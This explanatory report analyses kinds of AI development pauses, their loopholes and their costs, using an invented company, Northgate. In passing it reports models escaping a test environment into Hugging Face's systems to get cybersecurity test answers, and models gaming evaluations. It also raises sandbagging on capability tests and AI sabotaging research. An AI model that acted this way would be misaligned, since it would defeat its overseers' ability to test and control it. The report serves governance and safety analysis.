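# Training Pauses and Deployment Pauses by AI Developers: Cost, Verification and Credibility

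## How a frontier model is made, used and released

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a pause is a developer's decision to stop some part of its work on a model for the sake of safety, usually until it has better safeguards. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These systems write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Campaigners, company employees and the companies themselves have all spoken of pausing since 2023, but not always in the same sense. A developer may halt a training run, decline to train anything larger, keep a finished model from the public, or restrict what its own staff do with the model. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made and who can use it at each stage.

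### Weights, inference and compute

A model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes a model as a network of small processing units with connections between them. The weights set the strength of each connection. Training gradually adjusts them, using an enormous number of examples, so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model can do, so developers have to test it. Once training stops, the weights are a file that the developer can copy, encrypt or delete, and that a thief can steal.

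Inference means running a trained model to get output. A customer uses inference when asking a chatbot to plan a trip, and so does an engineer at the company when asking the same model to fix a bug.

Training and inference both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents. In 2024 OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. Largely the same chips can do either job, so a developer has to divide its compute between building the next model and serving customers of the current one. At Anthropic the next model gets more. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic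 spent less than that in the whole of 2025, with about $4.1 billion going on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. The customers' share appears to have fallen, but this may be an artefact of comparing an estimate based on press reports with a figure from a stock-market filing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

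### From experiments to a working model

Researchers begin work on a new model by testing changes to its design, data and training method on a small scale. They then carry out derisking runs, which are rehearsals meant to catch problems before the expensive main training run. At this point the developer has code, measurements, some small models with no commercial value, and an increasingly firm plan for the full model. Only its own researchers have access to any of this.

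The experiments and research that come before a model's final training run take most of the spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI sees a similar tilt towards experiments at other labs.

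Pretraining is the giant computation in which a model acquires broad knowledge and language from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other data. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At intervals the engineers save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that point, from which they can resume after a hardware fault or a change of mind. A halt in the middle of pretraining therefore leaves the developer with its latest checkpoint and many idle chips, which it can use for other work the same day. If the run finishes, the developer has a base model, which is knowledgeable but follows instructions poorly and is not yet a product. The people with access to it are mostly the team that ran the training.

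The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), along with some simpler fine-tuning on chosen examples. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this later training as only moderately heavy on compute but very heavy on labour. It also finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from this training and from letting models reason for longer in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger. RL differs from pretraining in two ways that matter for a pause. It has no natural end, because developers alternate between training and testing until they judge the results good enough. Its checkpoints are also usable, and a model halfway through RL may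 already outperform the one on sale, whereas a model halfway through pretraining is of little use.

Developers test models throughout this process, and more intensively before a launch. By then the developer has a candidate, a set of weights it might release. It uses inference and staff time to test whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Only its testers and sometimes a few outside assessors have access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these tests could miss a dangerous ability because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

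Testing a model can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that no customer had ever had access to. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that both were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

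### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff can start using a new model long before the public sees it. The developer holds the weights, connects the model to whatever internal tools it likes, and runs inference on compute that could otherwise train a successor or earn revenue. Thousands of employees may have access, and so may automated agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks with little supervision. Some models are never released. OpenAI described the stronger model in the Hugging Face breach as an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release.

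Companies and policymakers use "deployment" for both this internal use and release to customers, which causes much of the confusion about pauses. Outsiders can see much less of the internal use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how developers build and deploy advanced models is limited in general, and most limited for systems that stay within the company.

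Internal use was once a minor activity that let developers try out the product, but it is now part of how they make models. Nolan reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code its engineers merged into the company's codebase. Models also produce artificial training data for other models. For example, a smaller model can train on the output of a larger "teacher" model. RL is largely inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the attempt can be scored.

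Training a model and using one now overlap, so a rule about either can affect the other. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example in its set of proposals *How to pace the US frontier*. If a government temporarily banned companies from training new frontier models, a company could use its existing models during the ban to generate a stockpile of training data for its next run.

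The deeper worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors and each generation arrives faster than the last. People disagree about how close the companies are to this, but a model can contribute to it without having any paying customers. The AI Futures Project also warns that a capable enough model doing AI research could sabotage that research or train the next model to serve the current model's aims.

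### Release, limited and general

The developer turns the weights into a product through ordinary engineering, adding a chat window or a programming interface, tools such as web search, and filters that block harmful requests and answers. It may then choose a limited release, giving access only to selected outside organisations. At this stage it still spends little on inference and knows who its users are. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 in 2026, when it delayed the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers under pressure from US officials concerned about the model's capabilities.

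With general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. Inference becomes a large cost, but customers pay for it. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent roughly 60% of that on running its models. Developers also keep training a model after launch, which costs far less than pretraining a new one. Unless something prevents them, they can train on records of how customers used it.

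Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on who holds the weights. Users of a closed model send requests to servers the developer controls and never receive the weights, so the developer can switch the model off. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored access. An open-weight developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which it can't recall the model or monitor its use.

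### What a promise to pause looks like

Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company says it will have in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve such companies in December 2025. The typical framework names some capability thresholds and describes how the company will protect the weights from theft and what other safeguards it will put in place before release. Many companies also promise to halt deployment or development if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR lists the conditions for halting deployment and for halting development as separate elements. In its comparison, Amazon had conditions only for deployment, and the chipmaker NVIDIA only for development.

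*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, outlines such a promise made by several companies. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer pauses certain research and development activities, and other developers pause related work once notified. They study the problem, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

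An invented company, Northgate, shows how a promise to pause can allow very different actions. Its framework contains this commitment: "If a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, we will pause until our monitoring catches 95 out of 100 staged attempts." Halfway through RL, a checkpoint of its new model gets into the test network, and the monitoring catches only 70 attempts out of 100, so the condition for pausing is met. Northgate could stop the RL run and put the checkpoint in storage. Or it could finish the run, postpone the launch, and let 2,000 of its programmers use the model every day to build the next one. In either case, it could truthfully say that it had paused.

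### "Pause" in 2023, "pacing" in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the best-known call for a pause, was about training. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. They did not ask OpenAI to take GPT-4 off the market, and labs could go on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

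In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies wrote of "pacing" AI development rather than pausing it. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signers within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It had more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's statement *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown" was one reason so many people could sign. The AI Futures Project takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above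 a given level of capability come into existence, including those a company keeps to itself. The signers' emphasis on automated research suggests that they also had such models in mind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The company also said that it had deactivated and encrypted the stronger of the two models and restricted its researchers' access to it. Stopping a training run and restricting access to an existing model are separate steps, and a developer can take either without changing what it sells. A developer that says only that it will pause has therefore not specified which activity will stop.

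## Four kinds of pause and what each leaves running

Northgate could do almost anything and still claim to have paused, because no specific act would clearly break its promise. Each of the four kinds of pause prohibits a specific act but allows much other work to continue.

### What breaks each pause

A training pause means halting a run that is under way, or putting off one that is ready to start. Any further update to the model's weights breaks the pause, whether it comes from pretraining, RL or fine-tuning. Updates to a copy must count too, or an engineer could load last week's checkpoint under another name and continue training. *Coordinated Pausing* draws a similar boundary, covering fine-tuning and runs that the developer has scheduled but not begun. During the pause, the company can still sell its existing models, run small experiments and get more work out of each chip. It may also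 soon put the idle chips to other uses, since *Coordinated Pausing* relays advice that developers plan ahead which projects will fill the vacant compute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic continued its research when it put off pretraining its next model in late 2026.

In a scaling pause, a developer trains no model beyond a stated size or capability. It breaks the pause if it starts a run that will exceed the limit or continues one that already has. It may still train as much as it likes below the limit, and sell and use every model it has. The limit can be an amount of compute, a score on capability tests, or a measurement taken during training.

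OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and pretraining loss is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. His proposal is a scaling pause with a condition for lifting it. Developers would not cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

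In a release pause, a developer withholds a trained model from the public. Giving customers access to the model or publishing its weights breaks the pause. The developer can continue training, let its own staff use the model for any purpose, and keep selling older models. Withdrawing a model that customers already have is a further step, which *Coordinated Pausing* lists separately.

An internal-use limit restricts what the developer's own staff and systems, including automated agents, may do with a trained model. The limit can cover nearly all use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company cut off staff access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and later restored limited access.

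The limit may also bar only one use of a model. A waiting period keeps a new model out of capability research for a fixed time after training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 60 to 90 days, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents this as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. During the wait, the company can test the model, sell it and use it for accounting or customer service. Its capability research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe as only slightly behind the new one.

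### How the pauses nest

If Northgate pauses training before a run starts, it also can't release the model or use it internally while the pause lasts, because the model doesn't exist. A scaling pause has the same effect on every model above the threshold. But a halt partway through a run is weaker, because it leaves a checkpoint that someone can use or even sell.

Release and internal use can be paused separately. Northgate can keep a model from customers while its programmers use it every day, or it can sell a model that its own researchers may not use. The second case could easily arise if researchers had to wait before using a new model. The public would then get the model before the researchers could use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and considers it good for society's ability to respond.

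A very strict limit on internal use can also stop training, because RL is largely inference. OpenAI came near this after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the workloads one by one. A complete ban on internal use would also block the tests a developer needs to judge whether a release is safe.

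### Four pauses against five dangers

The pauses stop different activities, so they protect against different risks. The table assumes that one developer pauses alone and does what it promised.

| Danger | Training pause | Scaling pause | Release pause | Internal-use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Partly | Partly | No | Only if it locks the weights away |
| Harmful behaviour during training and testing | In training, but not in testing | Only above the line | No | Only if it covers tests and training |
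| Misuse by outsiders | Delays it for new models | Only above the line | Mostly | No |
| Faster AI research | Slightly | Partly | No, and may speed it up | Partly, and most directly |
| Power gathering in one company | Partly | Partly | No, and may make it worse | Partly |

**Theft of the weights.** A training pause that starts before the run leaves no new weights to steal, but one that starts halfway leaves a checkpoint, which may already be valuable if RL has begun. A scaling pause keeps the most tempting target from existing but doesn't change the risk to models below the limit. A release pause doesn't reduce the risk, because the finished weights sit on the company's servers just as they would after a launch. An internal-use limit helps only if it includes encrypting the weights and restricting who can unlock them, as OpenAI did with the stronger model in the Hugging Face breach. The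 AI Futures Project judges US companies to be far from secure against a foreign state, and *Coordinated Pausing* calls for developers to strengthen protection against theft once a pause begins.

**Harmful behaviour during training and testing.** A training pause prevents harmful behaviour while a model attempts tasks in RL, but the Hugging Face breach happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which a training pause allows. A scaling pause would have helped only if its size cap were low enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cap at the size of the newest product would probably have allowed that model. A release pause on the research model would have changed nothing, since OpenAI never meant to release it. An internal-use limit could have prevented the breach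 if it had covered the evaluations, but such limits usually exempt testing. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its own version.

A release pause protects best against misuse by outsiders, because a criminal would have to steal the weights or get in through someone who has access. A training pause delays his access to the next model but leaves him the ones already on sale. A scaling pause keeps the models he can use below a set threshold, but only in whatever the threshold measures. An internal-use limit gives no protection, since it restricts the company's own researchers and he can still buy the model. The think tank IFP worries most about fields where attack advances faster than defence, and notes that current models can already design working viral genomes. In such fields, withholding a model is useful mainly if someone uses the time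 to build defences.

The four kinds of pause differ in how much they slow AI research. A training pause leaves researchers with their current AI assistants and more free chips, so it slows them only by delaying a better assistant. A scaling pause keeps their assistants below the pause's limit while it lasts, although researchers can use those assistants to look for better training methods. A release pause doesn't slow researchers, and it may speed them up if the company gives them the compute that customers of the new model would have used. An internal-use limit restricts the research directly, and how much it slows the work depends on how far the permitted models lag behind the company's best.

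**Concentration of power.** IFP says a widening gap between a company's internal and public models could give it economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion, but admits that this is speculative. A release pause can make the problem worse because the company keeps its strongest model to itself. A training pause holds the company's best model at its current level while rivals catch up, but doesn't itself remove any existing lead. A scaling pause caps that lead. An internal-use limit narrows the gap if it covers most uses, but a waiting period still lets the company use its new model to trade on financial markets or probe a rival's network.

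### Hard cases

Suppose Northgate has two models in RL, Heron, which it plans to sell, and Finch, a research model of about the same size. If it stops RL on Heron and continues with Finch, it has paused training only on Heron. Companies do limit pauses in this way. The two-week RL pause that OpenAI described in August 2026 covered its latest models "intended for deployment", though the company also held back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". The distinction makes sense for some dangers. If Northgate fears that customers will misuse Heron, it has no reason to pause Finch. If it fears that a model will break out of its test environment, whether it plans to sell the model doesn't affect the risk. *Coordinated Pausing* would extend the pause to similar models, based on features such as architecture,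 size, training data or compute, but it leaves open how similar they must be. Northgate could settle this by pausing every model at least as capable as Heron was when its training stopped.

Now suppose Northgate halts both runs and 300 of its engineers start writing code with Heron's last checkpoint. This doesn't break the training pause, because the weights haven't changed. If Heron was well into RL, the engineers may have a better assistant than anything on the market, and may have it weeks earlier than planned, because Northgate would otherwise have finished the run first. They could then use it to design Heron's successor. To prevent that, Northgate would also have to limit internal use of the checkpoint.

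In another version, Northgate finishes Heron, finds that it is too good at breaking into networks, and withholds it. Northgate then has Heron write two million worked solutions to programming problems, trains a smaller model on them, and sells the smaller model. No customer has ever used Heron, so Northgate has kept its release pause. Yet the public now has some of Heron's skill through this kind of training, called distillation. Whether the smaller model also learned to break into networks depends on what was in the solutions, and Northgate can find out only by testing it as strictly as it tested Heron. A careful release pause would therefore cover models trained on the withheld model's output, at least until they pass the same tests.

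Data can also flow from customers back to the developer. If Northgate may sell Heron but not use it for research, it can let an outside firm generate training data with Heron and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project spotted this problem in its own plan to make companies spend most of their compute on customers, and would have the companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

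A developer can keep to a cap on compute and still train much stronger models if it learns to use compute more efficiently. Northgate promises never to use more than a certain amount of compute in a training run. Over the next year it keeps the promise, but its researchers learn to get the same result from a third of the compute, and the next model, trained right at the limit, is far stronger than the last. Northgate has kept its scaling pause if it defined the pause by size, but not if it defined it by capability. Such efficiency gains are large at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, and who therefore prefers perplexity to compute as a measure.

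A cap on perplexity would cover better pretraining algorithms, but developers would have to set it with the current pace of progress in mind. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's published measurements of perplexity on held-out code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A cap set 0.05 below the best current model's log perplexity would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one.

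However, perplexity doesn't capture the effects of training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the general point that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL at all. A developer that had reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into RL, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

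There are also simpler ways around a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. Comparisons between companies can mislead even if no one cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any shared limit.

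Northgate could set its cap by tested capability instead, which would count gains from any source. But engineers know a run's compute before it starts and can test capability only once they have a model, so they could cross a capability cap by accident. A company might also train its model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that, for example by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and seeing how much it improves. Using both caps looks better than using either alone, because the compute cap gives a warning before the run and the capability cap covers gains that don't come from more compute.

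Finally, Northgate withholds Heron from the public but gives access to fifty partner firms with 90,000 employees between them. This keeps a promise to pause general release but breaks a promise to allow no outside access. The hold Anthropic announced in November 2026 was on general release, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first.

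This kind of limited release has advantages over both alternatives. Northgate can watch fifty known firms much more closely than millions of strangers, and if the firms run banks or write widely used software, they can repair weaknesses before criminals have a model like Heron. But a criminal could get in with one stolen password, and fifty-one companies now share the advantage that Northgate held alone. If a partner builds Heron into an app that anyone can download, the public is using Heron and the release pause is over.

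### What a pause statement has to name

"We have paused" means little unless Northgate names the model, the activity, the length of the pause and the condition for resuming. IFP similarly considers "pacing" vague until someone specifies which research activities are too risky and at what threshold.

A pause that has a fixed length but no condition for resuming work ends on schedule, even if nobody has fixed anything. If it has only a condition, it may last for years, or it may end the next day if the developer decides whether it has met the condition.

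Real announcements tend to leave out either the length of the pause or a test for ending it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI gave no length and was the only judge of whether it had met that condition. Amodei was more specific about Anthropic's delay. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) specifies a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. It also gives the purpose, mainly better security for the weights and better alignment, but no test of whether six weeks had been enough.

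Northgate's original promise, by contrast, contained an unusually good condition but omitted the model, the activity and any minimum length. A better version would be: "We will not update the weights of Heron, of any copy of Heron, or of any model that matches Heron on our hacking tests, for at least 30 days. After that we will resume only when our monitoring catches 95 out of 100 staged attempts, in a trial run by an outside assessor." This wording would still let Northgate's 2,000 programmers use the checkpoint every day, but it would make that clear to readers.

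## Sunk compute and what each kind of pause costs

Northgate's improved promise would freeze Heron's weights for at least 30 days. The cost of the freeze depends on how far the training run has progressed. The hundreds of millions of dollars already spent on Heron should not influence whether Northgate pauses, but because of that spending, Northgate faces a different choice than it did before the run.

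### Why the money already spent drops out

Sunk compute is compute already spent on a model, which no later decision can recover. If Northgate has put $600 million into a run, that money is gone whether it finishes the run or deletes every checkpoint, so it should compare only what it still has to pay with what it can still get.

As a developer spends money on a training run, the remaining cost falls. Before the run, it weighs the full cost against the value of the model, but partway through it weighs only the remaining cost against that value. Once the run ends, releasing the model costs little more and the revenue is within reach. A project can therefore be worth finishing even though it was never worth starting. Suppose Northgate begins a $1 billion run and learns, after spending $600 million, that the model will earn only $900 million. It would not have started had it known this, but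 it should now finish, because spending another $400 million will bring in $900 million. To an outsider, this could look like wasting more money on a failed project.

The same reasoning applies to money that a developer has not yet paid but can't avoid paying. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company either could not cancel about 80% of that or would owe it regardless of usage. If Anthropic halts a run, it still owes most of the chip bill, so the cost of the halt is whatever else the chips could have done, not the bill itself.

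Engineers can resume a halted run from a checkpoint, but the checkpoint loses value over time. Rivals release better models, so the finished model will attract fewer customers. Training methods also improve, and at some point a fresh run would need less compute than finishing the old one. If Northgate still has 40% of the compute to use, a fresh run could match Heron with less than that once methods are more than 2.5 times as efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Northgate's researchers made under their compute cap, this would take about ten months. A six-week halt is much shorter than that, but an open-ended one might last long enough.

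### Most of the spending comes before the run

Sunk compute includes more than final training runs, which accounted for only an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute and MiniMax spent $141 million.

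The percentages are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% if one video model is excluded. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run because experiments leave chips idle more often.

No comparable breakdown covers a frontier run in 2026, but the published totals allow a guess. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $750 million a week, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If two thirds of that goes to R&D, in line with the first-half figures in Anthropic's filing, and final runs take 10% to 20% of the R&D share, Anthropic would be spending $2.7 billion to $5.3 billion a year on final runs. That is around $1 billion per model if it trains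 four large models a year. The 10% to 20% range is the weakest assumption, because it comes from much smaller companies in 2024.

If the ratio is anywhere near right, most of a model's cost is sunk before the final run begins, because the developer has already paid for the failed ideas, the rehearsals and the synthetic data. What it learned will also help with later models, so not all of that cost belongs to one model. Still, a developer deciding whether to delay a run that is ready to start is in much the same position as one deciding whether to stop a run halfway.

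Developers make some of the commitment even earlier, when they order the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic typically secures capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that contractual payments of $69.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic signed for much of this capacity before it could know what the models trained on it would be like, or whether it would want to pause them.

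### Four costs, unevenly spread

A pause can cost a developer the use of its chips, revenue, its lead over rivals, and research output.

Idle chips are mainly a cost of training pauses, which take work away from a large block of hardware all at once. A scaling pause leaves fewer chips idle, because the developer can use the same hardware for smaller runs. A release pause comes after training is over, so it affects only the chips set aside to serve the new model, and these can serve the old one. An internal-use limit frees the chips that staff would have used to run the model.

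The main cost of a release pause is the revenue the developer goes without while it lasts. A training pause delays revenue. A scaling pause gives up anything extra that customers would have paid for a larger model. A waiting period costs no revenue directly, since the model is on sale throughout.

A developer also risks losing existing revenue if its best product stands still while others improve. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic's filing described its revenue, about $17 billion in the third quarter, as mostly based on consumption and often without long-term contracts. Customers who pay by use can move to a rival within days. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so losing one of them could hurt.

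Every kind of pause erodes a developer's lead over rivals, though an internal-use limit does so less directly, by slowing the next model rather than the current one. Leads are already short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also argues that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its capabilities stayed fixed. Followers spend less to catch up because they need not repeat the leader's failed experiments. They can learn from publications and rumours, or train on the output of the leader's models.

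This is also why a company loses more by pausing alone than by pausing along with all the others. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the whole US industry halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. A single company that pauses gets little of this benefit, because its followers can copy its American rivals instead.

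A developer that limits internal use mainly loses research output. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour (including work done by AI systems) raised to the power 0.55, times R&D compute raised to the power 0.45. An internal-use limit takes away a better AI assistant, which lowers the labour term. A training pause postpones the better assistant but may raise the compute term in the meantime, since researchers can use the idle chips for experiments. If a final run takes a fifth of R&D compute, pausing it would give experiments a quarter more compute, and the formula then yields about 10% more software progress while the pause lasts.

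Developers seem to care a great deal about the cost of falling behind. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, and it will pace development only if the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus is partly meant to warn investors of what could go wrong, so the filing may overstate the danger of falling behind.

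### When freed chips find other work

A training pause need not leave chips idle, because a developer with unmet demand can use them to serve customers. Anthropic predicted in its draft prospectus that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

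*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at a higher price than its long-term capacity, because demand had exceeded the capacity it had ordered. Chips from a halted training run could replace some of this more expensive compute when the short-term deals expire.

A developer could in principle move a very large part of its compute from capabilities research to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which pacing cuts research from around 65% of a company's compute to 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and nobody knows how far prices would have to fall before customers bought that much more.

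A developer without enough customers of its own can rent chips to a competitor. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX already rents part of its data-centre capacity to companies including Anthropic and Google. Renting out chips brings in money but may not improve safety, since the tenant can use them to train models.

Contracts rarely require a developer to leave its chips idle, but they can prevent it from saving money by giving the chips up. Anthropic can end its two SpaceX agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice, but it can't give notice on the first until January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' timeline. A six-week pause would end before the 90 days were up. Anthropic would also hesitate to give up capacity that takes more than a year to replace.

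Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Large developers now use several kinds of chip, and a model runs only on those for which engineers have adapted it. A training cluster has its chips in one place with very fast connections between them. It can also serve customers, but that work doesn't need those connections, so the developer gets less for its money. Dean and Larsen put idle compute at 7% even without a pause, counting spare chips, breakdowns and racks not yet in use.

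The terms of a pause can strongly affect its cost. The AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure would make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave idle any that those customers didn't want. A pause after a security incident may also shut down the cluster until engineers have checked it, much as OpenAI halted workloads until they had been checked after the Hugging Face breach.

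### Heron at week 12

The figures in this example are illustrative. Heron's final run takes 20 weeks on 100,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the top of the price range Denain and Wu assume for older chips, the run costs about $50 million a week, or $1 billion in all. Epoch AI thinks training runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months, and 20 weeks is well within that limit. The experiments before the run cost $4 billion, at $200 million a week, so the final run accounts for a fifth of the $5 billion total.

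Northgate expects Heron to add $400 million a week to its revenue at launch. Serving those customers would cost $160 million a week, which leaves $240 million. For comparison, Epoch AI (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, or about $2 billion a week.

Heron loses 3% of its value every week from the planned launch date, whether or not it is on sale, because rivals keep improving. At that rate, its value halves in about 23 weeks, which roughly fits the 6-to-7-month lag of open-weight models. If Northgate launches on time, its total earnings from Heron are $240 million divided by 0.03, or $8 billion.

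Northgate's own researchers would also benefit. Suppose Heron makes research labour 20% more productive than the best model they have now. In Tadepalli's formula, that is worth the same as a 25% increase in research compute, which would cost Northgate $50 million a week. If that value declines at the same 3% rate, internal use is worth about $1.7 billion in total.

At the end of week 12, the run is 60% complete. Northgate has spent $600 million on it, and finishing it will cost another $400 million. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. Throughout, the cost of the experiments is sunk, and the run's chip time is priced at the rental rate, on the assumption that the chips could earn that much elsewhere.

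| Choice | Chip time | Sales | Research | Net, counted from before the run | Net, counted from week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never start the run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No longer possible |
| Scrap the run at week 12 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Finish and release on time | −1.0 | +8.0 | +1.7 | +8.7 | +9.3 |
| Halt for six weeks, chips redirected | −1.0 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +7.1 | +7.7 |
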